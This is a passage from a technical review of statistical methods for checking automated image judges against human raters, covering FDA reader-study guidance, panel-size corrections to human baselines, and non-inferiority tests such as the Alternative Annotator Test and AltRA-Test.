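| Truthers | Verification panel |
| Test cases | Verification set |
| Detection software | Automated judge |
| Readers | No exact counterpart; the closest is a human rater whom researchers compare with the panel |

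The FDA's rule separates truthers from readers. *AtelierEval* separates the exemplar panel from the verification panel, which in radiology would mean separating the annotators of the training scans from the truthers. The guidance doesn't explicitly recommend this. It recommends that the test cases be independent of those used in development, but the same person could still label both sets. The guidance is therefore a precedent for dividing expert roles in general, but not for this particular division. Its rule on readers is more directly useful for computing a human baseline, because a rater's agreement with an average that includes their own scores is too high for the same reason as the truther's 84%.

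The bigger difference is that, for many diagnoses, further evidence from the patient's body can settle a disagreement about a scan, and can even show that a whole panel of truthers is wrong. A pathologist can examine tissue, for example. In screening mammography, Carey reports, the FDA pointed out that a doctor often needs a biopsy to distinguish the software's correct marks from its false alarms.

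Nothing comparable exists for an aesthetic score. If two panels disagree about a picture's composition, researchers can only ask more people and decide whose judgments to count. The choice of panel therefore matters even more than in radiology. Checklist items, such as the colour of an alarm clock, are closer to a diagnosis.

Medicine, too, will increasingly have cases with no biopsy to check against. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. In a passage that Digital Health Insights quotes, the agency suggests comparing many such devices with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with a median clinician. The standard would then be the judgment of qualified people, as it is for image judges.

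### Why a verification set wears out

The FDA discourages repeated use of test data because both the readers and the software may become tuned to it, "implicitly or explicitly". Explicit tuning could mean training on the test cases. Implicit tuning can happen even if the developers see only the overall score. They change the software, retest it and keep the change if the score goes up. Each score gives them a little information about the reference labels, and after enough rounds the software fits those labels better than it would fit new ones.

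Separate panels don't prevent developers from fitting a judge to the verification set. Developers' tuning choices pass information from the verification set to the judge, regardless of who scored the exemplars.

Suppose developers try several versions of a judge, all of which would correlate at 0.60 with the panel's ratings on an unlimited supply of pictures. They test each version on the same 100 pictures and report only the best result. If the chance errors of the versions are independent, the reported correlation will on average be roughly:

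| Versions tried | Best correlation on 100 pictures |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.74 |

All the versions are equally good, so the highest-scoring one should score about 0.60 on new pictures. In practice, versions of one judge make similar mistakes on the same pictures, which reduces the inflation. If their chance errors correlate at 0.75, the highest score among 20 versions would be about 0.66 instead of 0.71. Using more pictures also reduces the inflation. With 2,500 pictures and independent errors, the highest score among 20 versions would be about 0.62.

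However, having the verification panel rate more pictures doesn't correct for tastes particular to that panel. A version of the judge whose scores happen to match those tastes will still have an advantage, and only new raters can reveal this.

The FDA also says that if a company has changed only how its software displays its marks, new readers who know nothing of the earlier results may be enough without new cases. If the algorithm is new or retrained, the agency encourages using newly acquired cases.

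Since scans are hard to obtain, the FDA doesn't rule out reuse. A company that wants to reuse cases should draw them at random from a larger pool that grows over time, and remove scans made with outdated equipment or methods. It should recruit new readers for each study and set a small fixed limit on how often it uses each case, though the agency doesn't suggest a number. A "firewall" should keep everyone involved in developing the algorithm away from the data, so that they see only summary results. The company should also log every use of the data, including tests whose results it never reports.

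The log matters because a score of 0.71 on the first attempt is much better evidence than the same score on the twentieth. Builders of image judges seldom have a similar log. Once a benchmark has published its human ratings, anyone can test as many judges on them as they like, and nobody knows how many attempts came before a published score. Image researchers can make new test pictures in seconds, but they lack expert time, so the ratings are harder to replace than the pictures.

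When a company reuses test cases, the FDA asks it to report results separately for old and new cases. The agency accepts that the smaller subsets give wider confidence intervals but still considers the trend informative. For example, an image judge might correlate with the panel at 0.80 on 300 reused pictures and at 0.70 on 100 new ones. The 95% confidence interval for the new pictures would run from about 0.58 to 0.79, so the drop would suggest, but not prove, that the judge had been tuned to the reused pictures.

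### Choosing one judge out of four

*Order Is Not Layout* is a good example of choosing a judge on a verification set. It tests whether image generators put whatever the prompt mentions first on the left. In one test, the prompt gives no reason to put either thing on a particular side, as with a standing cat and a standing dog. In another, the prompt order conflicts with reality, as when it mentions the 3 on a clock face before the 9, which belongs on the left. Other tests check whether a generator editing an existing picture gives an action to the wrong figure.

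Expert annotators labelled 2,400 pictures from nine generators, 400 for each of six measures. They gave each picture one of three labels, including one for unusable pictures, such as those with something missing. The researchers then ran four vision-language models on the same pictures and chose Qwen3-VL-8B, which had the highest kappa, as the only judge for the full benchmark.

| Labels from | Cohen's kappa | Same label as the experts | Left-right imbalance | Correct layout despite conflicting prompt order |
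|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | – | 90.3 | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.81 | 90% | 94.2 | 12.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.72 | 86% | 90.2 | 24.3% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.62 | 81% | 97.1 | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 7B | 0.47 | 74% | 54.9 | 23.8% |

The imbalance is 0 if the first-mentioned thing is equally often on the left and right, and 100 if it is always on the same side. The choice of judge mattered, because with LLaVA-Critic the researchers would have found a much weaker bias than the experts saw.

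Selecting Qwen3-VL on these labels probably inflated its kappa very little. With 2,400 pictures, the standard error of that kappa is only about 0.01, and Qwen3-VL leads the runner-up by 0.09. Even if all four judges had been equally good, picking the one with the highest kappa would have added only about 0.01. The result would be much less trustworthy if the researchers had compared fifty similar judges on 100 pictures.

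A second, untouched set of pictures labelled by other experts would still be useful, mainly to test what the first set didn't cover. The researchers don't report how many experts labelled the first set or how often they agreed, so readers can't tell how much the 0.81 depends on these particular people. They also don't say whether they adjusted the judge's instructions after seeing its mistakes on that set. If they did, they used the set to make more choices than the one among four models.

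The second set should also include photographs. To find out where the bias comes from, the researchers used the same judge on captioned photographs from the web. Among about 33,000 usable pairs from two datasets, the thing the caption mentioned first was on the left in 89% of cases in one dataset and 87% in the other. But the experts had labelled only generated images, and the judge answered differently worded questions about the photographs, so the kappa of 0.81 doesn't apply to these results. If the judge does about as well on photographs, roughly 500 labelled ones would be enough to estimate its kappa on them to within 0.05.

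## Measuring the human baseline: one judge and four annotators

The usual way to compute a human baseline is to treat each rater in turn as the judge. Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026) did this with four annotators in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*. Their judge agreed with the annotators slightly better than the annotators agreed with one another, but part of that difference comes from how the agreement is calculated.

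### The judge and its four annotators

Some image generators write a passage of text, called a think block, before they draw. To find out what this passage contributes, Xu and colleagues kept the generator and its random seeds fixed and changed only the passage. Their eight conditions included replacing it with filler, replacing it with a short description of the right object, and leaving it out. The prompts came from WISE, a benchmark whose prompts describe an object without naming it. The judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, received each picture with an explanation of what the picture should show. It scored the picture 0 if the object was missing, 1 if the picture was partly right or had clear errors, and 2 if it was clearly correct.

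The study's main results are differences between the judge's average scores for two conditions, so they depend heavily on the judge. To test the judge, the researchers sampled seven pictures for each combination of condition and judge score, for a total of 168 (8 × 3 × 7). Four annotators scored these pictures independently. They saw the same explanation as the judge, but not the condition, the think block or the judge's score.

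| Comparison | Annotators | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa with one annotator | 0.531 on average | 0.532 to 0.581 |
| Correlation with an average of annotators | 0.587 to 0.657 (average of the other three) | 0.698 (average of all four) |
| Weighted kappa with the majority of all four | – | 0.729 |

Every kappa in the top row measures agreement between two individual raters, so the values are directly comparable. The judge's kappas with the four annotators average 0.556, which is 0.025 higher than the average for pairs of annotators. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other. Pairs of annotators gave the same score 57.6% of the time, and average scores ranged from 0.82 for the strictest annotator to 1.26 for the most lenient.

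The judge's lead looks much larger in the other two rows, where it has an advantage that has nothing to do with its quality.

### Correcting for the size of the panel

The judge was compared with the average of all four annotators, but each annotator was compared with the average of only the other three. Noise and individual taste partly cancel out in an average, so an average of more people is easier to agree with. A fifth annotator who was no better than the others would therefore also have scored higher than they did if compared with all four.

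Comparing each annotator with the average of all four would raise the correlation to about 0.80, because that average includes the annotator's own scores. The leave-one-out method avoids this by using the average of the other three, but that makes the reference noisier.

A short calculation shows how much difference the extra person makes. Suppose the raters are exchangeable, meaning that their scores all have the same variance and any two raters correlate at r. Scale the variance to 1. The covariance between one rater and the average of m others is then r. The variance of that average is (1 + (m − 1)r)/m, because it combines m variances of 1 and m(m − 1) covariances of r, divided by m². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

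c(m) = r√m / √(1 + (m − 1)r).

To correct a human baseline, one solves the formula for r using the reported figure, then recomputes the correlation using the number of raters the judge was compared with. The midpoint of the annotators' range is 0.622, which gives an r of about 0.51 with m = 3. With m = 4, that r gives 0.64, which is the fair comparison for the judge's 0.698. The judge is still ahead, but by 0.06 instead of 0.08. Even the annotator with the highest correlation, 0.657, would reach only about 0.68 against four people.

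The yardstick may be slightly too low. A quadratic weighted kappa can't exceed the Pearson correlation between the same two sets of ratings, so an average kappa of 0.531 implies an average Pearson correlation of at least 0.53. That would raise the yardstick to at least 0.66. Xu and colleagues don't say which correlation coefficient they used, so the kappas and correlations may not be exactly comparable.

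A judge can also exceed the human baseline. A perfect judge, one that exactly reproduced the annotators' shared opinion, would correlate with the average of m people at c(m)/√r, which is 0.90 for these four annotators. A judge can therefore do better than a typical annotator and still miss much of what the annotators agree on.

### The same correction for AtelierEval

*AtelierEval* reports a Spearman correlation of 0.81 between its judge and the average of three experts, who had no part in building the judge's examples. For the experts themselves it reports 0.83, "estimated via leave-one-out cross-validation". If this means that each expert was compared with the average of the other two, then two individual experts correlate at about 0.78 on average, and a fourth expert would be expected to correlate at about 0.85 with the average of the three. The judge then falls short of a human expert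 by 0.04, twice the 0.02 that the benchmark reports. If 0.83 is instead the average correlation between two individual experts, the expected correlation for a fourth expert is 0.88 and the judge falls short by 0.07.

| Study | One rater against the others | One rater against a full panel | Judge against the full panel | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
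| *AtelierEval* | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.96 |

The formula is exact for Pearson correlations between exchangeable raters. For Spearman correlations it is approximate, because ranking averaged scores isn't the same as averaging ranks. Scores averaged over several people also have fewer ties than one person's whole-number scores.

Mean absolute error needs a similar correction. It is 0.29 for the experts and 0.33 for the judge, but the experts were again compared with a noisier average. The variance of the difference between one rater and the average of m others is proportional to 1 + 1/m. Averaging three others instead of two therefore shrinks the typical difference by about 6%, which would lower the experts' error from 0.29 to 0.27. The gap between the judge and an expert would then be about 0.06 instead of 0.04.

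### Few pictures and few raters

Differences of a few hundredths are small compared with the uncertainty in these figures. *AtelierEval* compared its judge with the experts on 360 items, and with that many, a single correlation of 0.81 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.77 to 0.84. The benchmark's 0.81, however, is an average over eight scoring dimensions, four for the written prompt and four for the picture. The judge doesn't rate the pictures in the 120 imitation tasks, where the aim is to reproduce a given image, so each picture dimension has only 240 items. With that many, the interval around 0.81 would be about 0.76 to 0.85. Averaging the eight dimensions reduces the uncertainty, but by less than it would if each dimension were scored on an independent set of items.

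The interval for Xu and colleagues' judge is wider. With 168 pictures, its figure of 0.698 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.77, which includes the human baseline of 0.64. This overlap doesn't quite settle whether the judge's lead is real, because the judge and the annotators rated the same pictures, so their chance errors are related. A better test would resample the pictures many times, compute both figures on each resample and look at how much the difference between them varies.

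More pictures can't make up for a shortage of raters. Suppose three experts correlate with a judge at 0.66, 0.70 and 0.74. The average is 0.70, but a 95% interval for the average across experts in general runs from about 0.60 to 0.80, even with enough pictures to measure each expert's correlation exactly. With ten experts whose correlations vary as much, it would run from 0.67 to 0.73. Both intervals assume that the experts are a random sample of the people whose opinion matters, which is rarely true when researchers recruit a panel through their own contacts.

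The judge's kappas with the four annotators vary unusually little, and the same calculation gives an interval of 0.52 to 0.59 for annotators like them. The average kappa between two annotators, 0.531, falls within that interval. The safest reading is therefore that the judge agreed with people about as well as another person would have. This is close to the researchers' conclusion that replacing the judge with a fifth annotator "would not make the measurement more reliable".

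Xu and colleagues sampled equal numbers of pictures with judge scores of 0, 1 and 2, so the sample has a different mix of scores from the full set of 3,110 pictures. They found that, without a correction, this distorted their estimate of the judge's bias by more than 0.38 points in one condition. After they weighted the pictures to restore the original mix, the judge's average score was only 0.067 below the annotators'.

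They describe this correction only for score levels, but the selection can also change correlations. Suppose any two raters, human or automated, correlate at 0.50 in the full set. If the even sampling increases the variance of the judge's scores by half, the judge's correlation with a person rises to roughly 0.58, but the correlation between two people rises only to about 0.56. If the sampling reduces the variance, the judge's correlation with a person falls more than the correlation between two people. A random sample avoids this problem, though it may contain few pictures with the rarer scores.

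### A bias that the baseline missed

Xu and colleagues then had two annotators score pictures for 40 new prompts under four of the conditions. For each prompt, the researchers subtracted an annotator's score in one condition from the same annotator's score in another, which cancels out the annotator's general strictness. They also placed pictures for the same prompt at least 30 positions apart so that the annotators wouldn't compare them directly.

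| Difference in score | Annotators | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Filler minus no think block | +0.08 ± 0.10 | −0.10 ± 0.09 |
| Generator's own text minus no think block | +0.56 ± 0.14 | +0.33 ± 0.15 |
| Correct description minus no think block | +0.59 ± 0.12 | +0.70 ± 0.15 |
| Correct description minus generator's own text | +0.03 ± 0.11 | +0.38 ± 0.11 |

The judge rated pictures made from a short, correct description of the object clearly better than pictures made from the generator's own, much longer text, but the annotators saw almost no difference. The researchers therefore claim only that the two kinds of text work equally well.

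The judge and the annotators differ by 2.2 standard errors in the last row. In four independent comparisons, at least one difference that large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the bias is likely but not certain. If it is real, it would have been hard to see in the earlier agreement figures, because a bias of 0.35 points in one of eight equally common conditions adds only about 2% to the variance of the judge's scores and lowers a correlation of 0.70 by less than 0.01. The researchers had also checked the 168 pictures for biases in individual conditions, but with 21 pictures per condition they could not have detected one smaller than about 0.45 points.

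A second judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, didn't reveal the problem either. It rescored all 3,110 pictures and rated the correct description 0.23 points above the generator's own text, almost the same as the first judge's 0.24. Both judges belong to the Qwen series, although Xu and colleagues describe the second as coming from a different family. The weighted kappa between the two judges was 0.685, higher than the first judge's kappa with any single annotator. That agreement may reflect shared biases as well as accuracy.

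Like these researchers, a developer comparing two image generators depends on the judge being equally strict with both. An overall correlation with human ratings barely measures this. Checking it requires people to rate both generators' pictures for the same prompts.

### Human baselines for yes-or-no labels

Comparing one rater with a majority vote raises the same problem as comparing one rater with an average. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether image generators respect negations such as "a non-red cup". Its evaluator detects the objects in a picture and measures their properties using specialised vision models instead of a vision-language model. The paper compares this evaluator and eight vision-language models with human labels for 600 pictures. Three annotators from a pool of 36 labelled each picture, answering a yes-or-no question about every object and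 statement. A picture passed if the majority approved every element.

The evaluator's kappa with the majority of three annotators was 0.72, and the best vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, reached 0.74. A held-out annotator reached only 0.66 against the other two. Elfatairy and colleagues call the human figure "a conservative reference, not an upper bound" and say that a higher kappa does not make an evaluator more reliable than a person.

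Two annotators make a particularly poor reference for yes-or-no questions, because they have no majority when they disagree. If a coin toss decides those cases, the combined answer is only as accurate as one annotator's. Suppose each annotator is independently right 90% of the time. A majority of three is then right 97% of the time, compared with 90% for two annotators and a coin toss. A held-out annotator will therefore agree with the combined answer of the other two on 82% of questions, while an equally accurate newcomer will agree with the majority of all three on 88%.

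In the study, held-out annotators gave the same verdict as the other two on 85.8% of pictures. If we treat each picture as one yes-or-no question and break ties at random, an equally good new annotator would agree with a majority of three on between 85.8% and 90.9% of pictures. The lower figure applies if all disagreements come from pictures that split people evenly, and the higher one if every picture is equally likely to cause a disagreement. The detector-based evaluator reached 87.2% and Qwen3-VL-32B reached 88.5%. Both are within the range, so we can't tell from these figures whether either is better or worse than a person.

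The result also depends on the measure. When Elfatairy and colleagues ranked the pictures by their share of correct elements, held-out annotators reached a Kendall correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for the detector-based evaluator and 0.63 for Qwen3-VL-32B. The annotators scored highest even though their reference was noisier.

Separate human baselines are useful when some questions are harder than others. The detector-based evaluator's kappa was 0.64 on positive statements and 0.56 on negated ones, while the annotators' kappa fell further, from 0.73 to 0.60. The evaluator was therefore closer to human agreement on the negated statements, despite its lower kappa there.

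The study drew on more people than a fixed panel of three, but its confidence intervals come from resampling pictures, not annotators. The researchers also fitted the evaluator's thresholds on 140 of the 600 pictures used to score it, which may have raised its agreement slightly. Scoring it on only the other 460 would have removed that advantage.

### Scoring the judge only where experts are unanimous

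Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a stricter reference in *SciGen-Verifier*. Their system checks scientific diagrams, explains any errors and suggests corrections. Two automated judges assess the explanations and corrections. To validate these judges, three experts independently labelled 300 examples, and the researchers used only those with unanimous labels as the reference.

On some tasks, requiring unanimity would discard many of the hardest cases. In the negation study, all three annotators agreed on 84.9% of statements overall but only 70.2% of negated ones, so the rule would have discarded about 30% of the statements the benchmark was built to test. For the scientific diagrams, the loss was probably small. Chen and colleagues report 98.3% agreement between experts. If that is an average over the three pairs, the experts disagreed on about eight of the 300 examples.

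The comparison of kappas is a bigger problem:

| Comparison | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Expert with expert | 98.3% | 0.83 |
| Explanation judge with experts | 95.3% | 0.79 |
| Correction judge with experts | 94.7% | 0.76 |

Chen and colleagues' judges disagreed with the experts on 4.7% and 5.3% of examples, about three times as often as the experts disagreed with one another. The paper still concludes from the kappas that the judges come close to the human ceiling, but the kappas are close only because the rarer label was more common in the judges' comparison than in the experts'. The experts' agreement of 98.3%, with a kappa of 0.83, implies that the rarer label made up about 5% of their labels. The same calculation for the judges gives about 13%. If the experts had agreed on 98.3% of examples in a set with that balance, their kappa would have been about 0.92, and the judges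 would have fallen short of it by 0.13 and 0.16 instead of 0.04 and 0.07.

### A baseline without a stated panel size

Correcting for panel size requires knowing how many people contributed to the reference. *VIF-Bench* (Oshima, Yoshimura and colleagues, 2026) evaluates pictures that generators compose from several reference images and visual instructions, such as arrows showing the wind direction. It compares three automated judges with human ratings of 168 randomly chosen pictures. On the average of six criteria, GPT-5 had a Pearson correlation of 0.78 with the human ratings, just below the 0.80 reported between humans. On how well the picture followed the written instructions, the correlation was 0.72 for GPT-5 and 0.63 between humans.

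Oshima and colleagues don't say how many people rated each picture or how they calculated the human figures. If these are average correlations between two individual raters, the fair yardstick depends on how many people's ratings they averaged for the comparison with GPT-5:

| People in the average | Yardstick for written instructions | Yardstick for the six-criterion average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
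| 2 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5's reported correlation | 0.72 | 0.78 |

On written instructions, GPT-5 would be ahead of a person with one or two raters per picture, about level with three, and slightly behind with five. On the six-criterion average, it would trail a person by 0.02 with one rater, growing to 0.09 with five.

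## Statistical tests for replacing a human rater with a model

A human baseline shows how a judge compares with a typical rater on one set of pictures. The result might differ with other pictures, so developers can't tell from the baseline alone whether they can replace a rater with the judge. Three recent statistical tests turn the comparison into a yes-or-no decision. Researchers developed them mainly for language models that label text, but the calculations are the same for image scores.

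### Why finding no difference is not enough

An ordinary significance test assumes that the judge and the person are equally good and checks for evidence against that. Finding no such evidence proves little, because with ten pictures almost any judge would be "not significantly different" from a person.

A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the judge is worse than a person by more than a tolerated amount, called the non-inferiority margin. The judge passes only if the data rule this out. A small sample makes the judge more likely to fail, so developers can't help it pass by collecting less data.

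The margin allows for some loss of agreement, which may be worth accepting because an automated judge is so much cheaper than a person. Developers have to set the margin before they see the results so that they can't widen it until the judge passes.

An equivalence test rules out large differences in both directions, so a judge fails it by agreeing with the raters either much less or much more than they agree with one another.

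### Holding out one annotator at a time

The Alternative Annotator Test, which Calderon and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a non-inferiority test. Several people and the judge rate the same items, and the test then proceeds as follows:

1. Hold out one annotator. For each item, measure how close the judge's score is to the scores of the remaining annotators, and how close the held-out annotator's score is to them. For ratings on a scale, the measure is the root mean squared error. For categories, it is the share of the remaining annotators who chose the same label.
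2. Credit the judge with the item if its score is at least as close as the held-out annotator's, and credit the annotator by the same rule. Both get credit for a tie.
3. Compare the judge's share of credited items, ρ_f, with the annotator's share, ρ_h. The judge wins if a paired t-test rejects the hypothesis that ρ_f ≤ ρ_h − ε, where ε is the margin.
4. Repeat this for every annotator and correct the p-values, because several comparisons give the judge several chances of a lucky win. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction keeps the expected share of false wins at 5% or less, even though the comparisons are related.
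5. Count the wins that remain. The judge passes if it has beaten at least half of the annotators.

The judge and the held-out annotator face the same remaining raters, so this comparison needs no correction for panel size, unlike the leave-one-out baseline.

Suppose three experts give a picture 3, 4 and 5, and the judge gives it a 4. With the third expert held out, the judge's error against the other two is 0.71 and the expert's is 1.58, so only the judge gets credit. Suppose that over 100 pictures the judge is closer on 25, the expert is closer on 35 and they tie on 40. Counting ties for both, the judge's share is 65% and the expert's is 75%. The ten-point gap is within the margin of 0.2, but the p-value is about 0.10, so the judge doesn't win. The same percentages on 300 pictures give a p-value of about 0.01. If the judge did equally well against the other two experts, it would beat all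 three after the correction, even though it was less accurate than each of them.

Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three annotators. With two, holding one out leaves a single person as the reference, and that person's quirks count as the consensus. With exactly three, the judge has to beat two of them, because beating one gives a win rate of only a third. The t-test needs at least 30 items, and 50 to 100 are usually enough with a margin of 0.2. A margin of 0.1 typically requires 100 to 150.

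### How much depends on the margin

The recommended margin is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. The test is most lenient for experts mainly because replacing them saves the most money. Experts also tend to agree more with one another, which makes them harder for a model to beat.

The choice of margin can decide whether a model passes. When Calderon and colleagues varied the margin for four models on ten datasets, nearly all the models passed above 0.3 and nearly all failed below 0.05. In their simulations, a model exactly as accurate as the annotators passed with fewer than 50 items at a margin of 0.2, but didn't pass with margins below 0.1.

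Ties can also help a poor judge. In SummEval, one of the datasets, experts rating the factual consistency of text summaries gave the top score of 5 in 89% of cases. A judge that always answered 5 would tie or win on nearly every item and pass the test without distinguishing good summaries from bad ones. The same problem can occur in image benchmarks when most pictures earn a 4 or a 5. Calderon and colleagues address it by giving more weight to items with rare scores.

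Testing each criterion separately also helps, because a single result for the whole dataset can hide differences between criteria. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models passed for colour features, such as a bluish glow, but did poorly on the asymmetry of the lesion and the irregularity of its border.

Researchers in other fields already use the test, with varying care. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) tests a judge of chatbot answers against three graduate students on sets of 74 and 72 questions. It reports the advantage rates and the corrected p-value for each student, so readers can see how close each comparison was.

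*From Directions to Regions* (2026), a paper on the inner workings of language models, is a less convincing example. In one task its model beat all three annotators, but the annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of only 0.29. Calderon and colleagues advise a smaller margin and more items when human agreement is low. In another task, the model and the annotators gave identical labels to all 29 samples, and the paper calls the model "statistically indistinguishable" from them. A non-inferiority test can't show that raters are indistinguishable, and 29 matches out of 29 are still compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 10%.

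### The Statistical Turing Test

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, proposed an equivalence test instead. They compute Krippendorff's alpha for a group of people, replace each person in turn with the model, and compute alpha again for each mixed group. They repeat this on random resamples of the items (bootstrapping), then use two one-sided t-tests to check whether the mixed groups' average alpha is within a margin of the all-human group's.

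Setting the margin requires a second, separate group of people who labelled the same items. The margin is a fraction, such as 0.5, of the difference between the two groups' alphas. The test needs at least four people, two per group, and at least 80 items.

| Dataset | Human alpha | Alpha with the model | Alpha with random labels | Margin | Larger p-value, model | Larger p-value, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
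| MovieLens (film ratings) | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.164 | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.505 |
| PolitiFact (truth of political statements) | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.034 | 0.155 | 0.092 |

A pass requires both p-values to be below 0.05, so the larger one determines the result. GPT-4o mini passed on film ratings and failed on political statements from PolitiFact. He et al. attribute the failure to the difficulty of fact-checking, which depends on knowledge and political beliefs. But the random labels came closer to passing on PolitiFact than the model did, so we can infer little about the model from its failure.

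One problem is that replacing one person in a group of 43 hardly changes alpha, even if the replacement labels are random. Another is that the margin would be close to zero if the two human groups happened to be equally consistent. The t-tests also treat the resamples as if they were separate observations, so running more resamples can lower the p-values without any new ratings. On MovieLens, the p-values did fall as the number of resamples grew.

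### AltRA-Test: drawing a new panel for every picture

Both tests require the same people to rate many of the same items. Collections of image preferences often don't meet this condition, because each vote may come from a different visitor and the dataset may not identify the voters. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) found that 11 of the 20 datasets they examined didn't meet the existing tests' requirements. Their test requires only that each item have at least three human ratings, which can come from anyone. Three of them also co-authored the Alternative Annotator Test.

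For a verification set of N pictures, one round of AltRA-Test works like this:

1. Draw N pictures at random from the set, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each drawn picture, draw k of its human ratings. The default is k = 3.
3. Make a copy of these ratings and replace one of them, chosen at random, with the judge's rating.
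4. Compute Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human ratings, α_h, and for the mixed ratings, α_m.
5. Compute α_m − α_h + ε, where the margin is ε = 0.1 × (3/k) × (1 − α_h).

After several hundred rounds, the judge passes if the 5% quantile of the results from step 5 is positive, which means the mixed panel's alpha stayed within the margin in at least about 95% of the rounds.

If human alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04, so the test has to show that the mixed panel's alpha exceeds 0.56. An average of 0.58 may not be enough. If the difference between the two alphas has a standard deviation of 0.02 across rounds, the 5% quantile of the difference plus the margin is −0.02 + 0.04 − 1.645 × 0.02 = −0.013, and the judge fails. Using four times as many pictures would halve the standard deviation and raise the quantile to about 0.004, so the judge would pass.

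The margin limits the loss for the whole panel, but it is easy to translate into a requirement for the judge. A panel of three contains three pairs of raters. After the replacement, one pair still consists of two people and the other two consist of the judge and a person. If the judge uses each score about as often as people do, then

α_m = (α_h + 2a)/3,

where a is the judge's agreement with a single person, on the same scale as alpha. The mixed panel stays within the margin if

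a > α_h − 0.15 × (1 − α_h).

If the human raters have an alpha of 0.60, the judge's agreement with individual people must be above 0.54. Replacing one rating changes alpha less in a larger panel, so the factor 3/k makes the margin smaller.

This gives a rough check on the judge in *AtelierEval*. If the three experts correlate with one another at about 0.78, the judge's correlation of 0.81 with their average implies a correlation of about 0.75 with a single expert. Treating these correlations as alphas, the limit is 0.78 − 0.15 × 0.22, which is also about 0.75. A judge at the limit would very probably fail AltRA-Test, but it might still pass the Alternative Annotator Test, which allows a wide margin for experts. Running both tests on the raw ratings would show whether the judge passes.

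### Simulations and real datasets

With real data, researchers seldom know whether a judge should pass. Omar and colleagues therefore simulated raters with known error rates. Each simulated rater gave an item its true label with a fixed probability and otherwise picked a label at random. The simulated model made errors either more or less often than the simulated human raters.

| Items | Better models that passed |
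|---|---|
| 100 | 88% |
| 150 | 94% |
| 200 | 98% |

With four possible labels, models worse than the people passed less than 5% of the time on average. The highest rate for any combination of error rates was 8%, for a model only slightly worse than the people. With two labels, only 82% of models better than the people passed, even with 200 items, because raters agree more often by chance and differences in quality are harder to see. At the same rate of false passes, AltRA-Test accepted more of the better models than either of the older tests.

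The real data covered 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, with 18 models as judges and 300 items per dataset. With the default prompt, which tells the model to reason before answering, the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. Whether a judge passed depended more on the task than on the model. Every judge passed on star ratings of restaurant reviews, and none passed on the persuasiveness of arguments.

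Adding five scored examples to the prompt didn't help overall. Judges passed in 35.3% of the combinations with the examples and 37.3% without them. Taking the best prompt for each judge and dataset raised the number of passes to 95, but that figure is too favourable because choosing among up to five prompts by their results on the test items is tuning on the verification set.

The correct labels are known for one image dataset, CIFAR-10H, so Omar and colleagues could check the test's verdicts there. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as an average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

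AltRA-Test and the older Alternative Annotator Test often disagree. On nine datasets suited to both, they gave the same verdict in 68 of 94 cases. On a dataset about irony, nine models passed AltRA-Test and none passed the older test. Developers therefore have to choose both the test and the margin in advance.

### Preferences between generated images

Five of the datasets consist of images. T2I-DPO contains preferences between pictures generated from a text prompt, and Vibe-Arena contains preferences between website landing pages. The other three contain labels for the expression on a face, the quality of a caption and the object in a photograph. The table compares the alpha required to pass with the alpha expected from a judge that picks labels at random, in the same proportions as people.

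| Dataset | Human alpha | Mixed panel must exceed | Expected with a random judge | Measured with ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2I-DPO | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.00 to 0.15 |
| Vibe-Arena | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.04 | −0.05 to 0.14 |
| FER+ (facial expressions) | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.28 to 0.54 |
| Flickr8k-Expert (captions) | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.64 to 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10H (objects) | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.65 to 0.90 |

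The test is hard to pass when people agree closely. No judge passed on the captions, although the best came within 0.02 of human alpha. On the two preference datasets, the required alpha is below what a random judge would produce. A random judge would usually still fail with 300 pairs, because the results vary too much from round to round, but it would probably pass with tens of thousands of pairs.

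This is why Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2. In their simulations with 200 items, a random judge never passed at alphas between 0.1 and 0.2, passed in 6% to 12% of runs at alphas between 0.05 and 0.1, and passed in most runs below that. They still report results for the preference datasets, but a pass there shows only that adding the judge wouldn't make the labels much less consistent than they already are.

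An alpha of 0.12 means that two people choosing between two pictures agree about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The usually recommended 100 items are too few here. By a rough calculation, a judge exactly as good as a typical voter would need about 180 pairs to have a 50% chance of passing.

Averaged votes can be useful even when individuals agree little. With an alpha of 0.12, the average votes of two separate groups of eight people would correlate at about 0.52, and those of two groups of thirty at about 0.80. If developers care about the preferences of a large audience, they can collect many votes per pair and compare the judge with the average. This measures how well the judge predicts the audience's average preference, not whether it can replace one voter.

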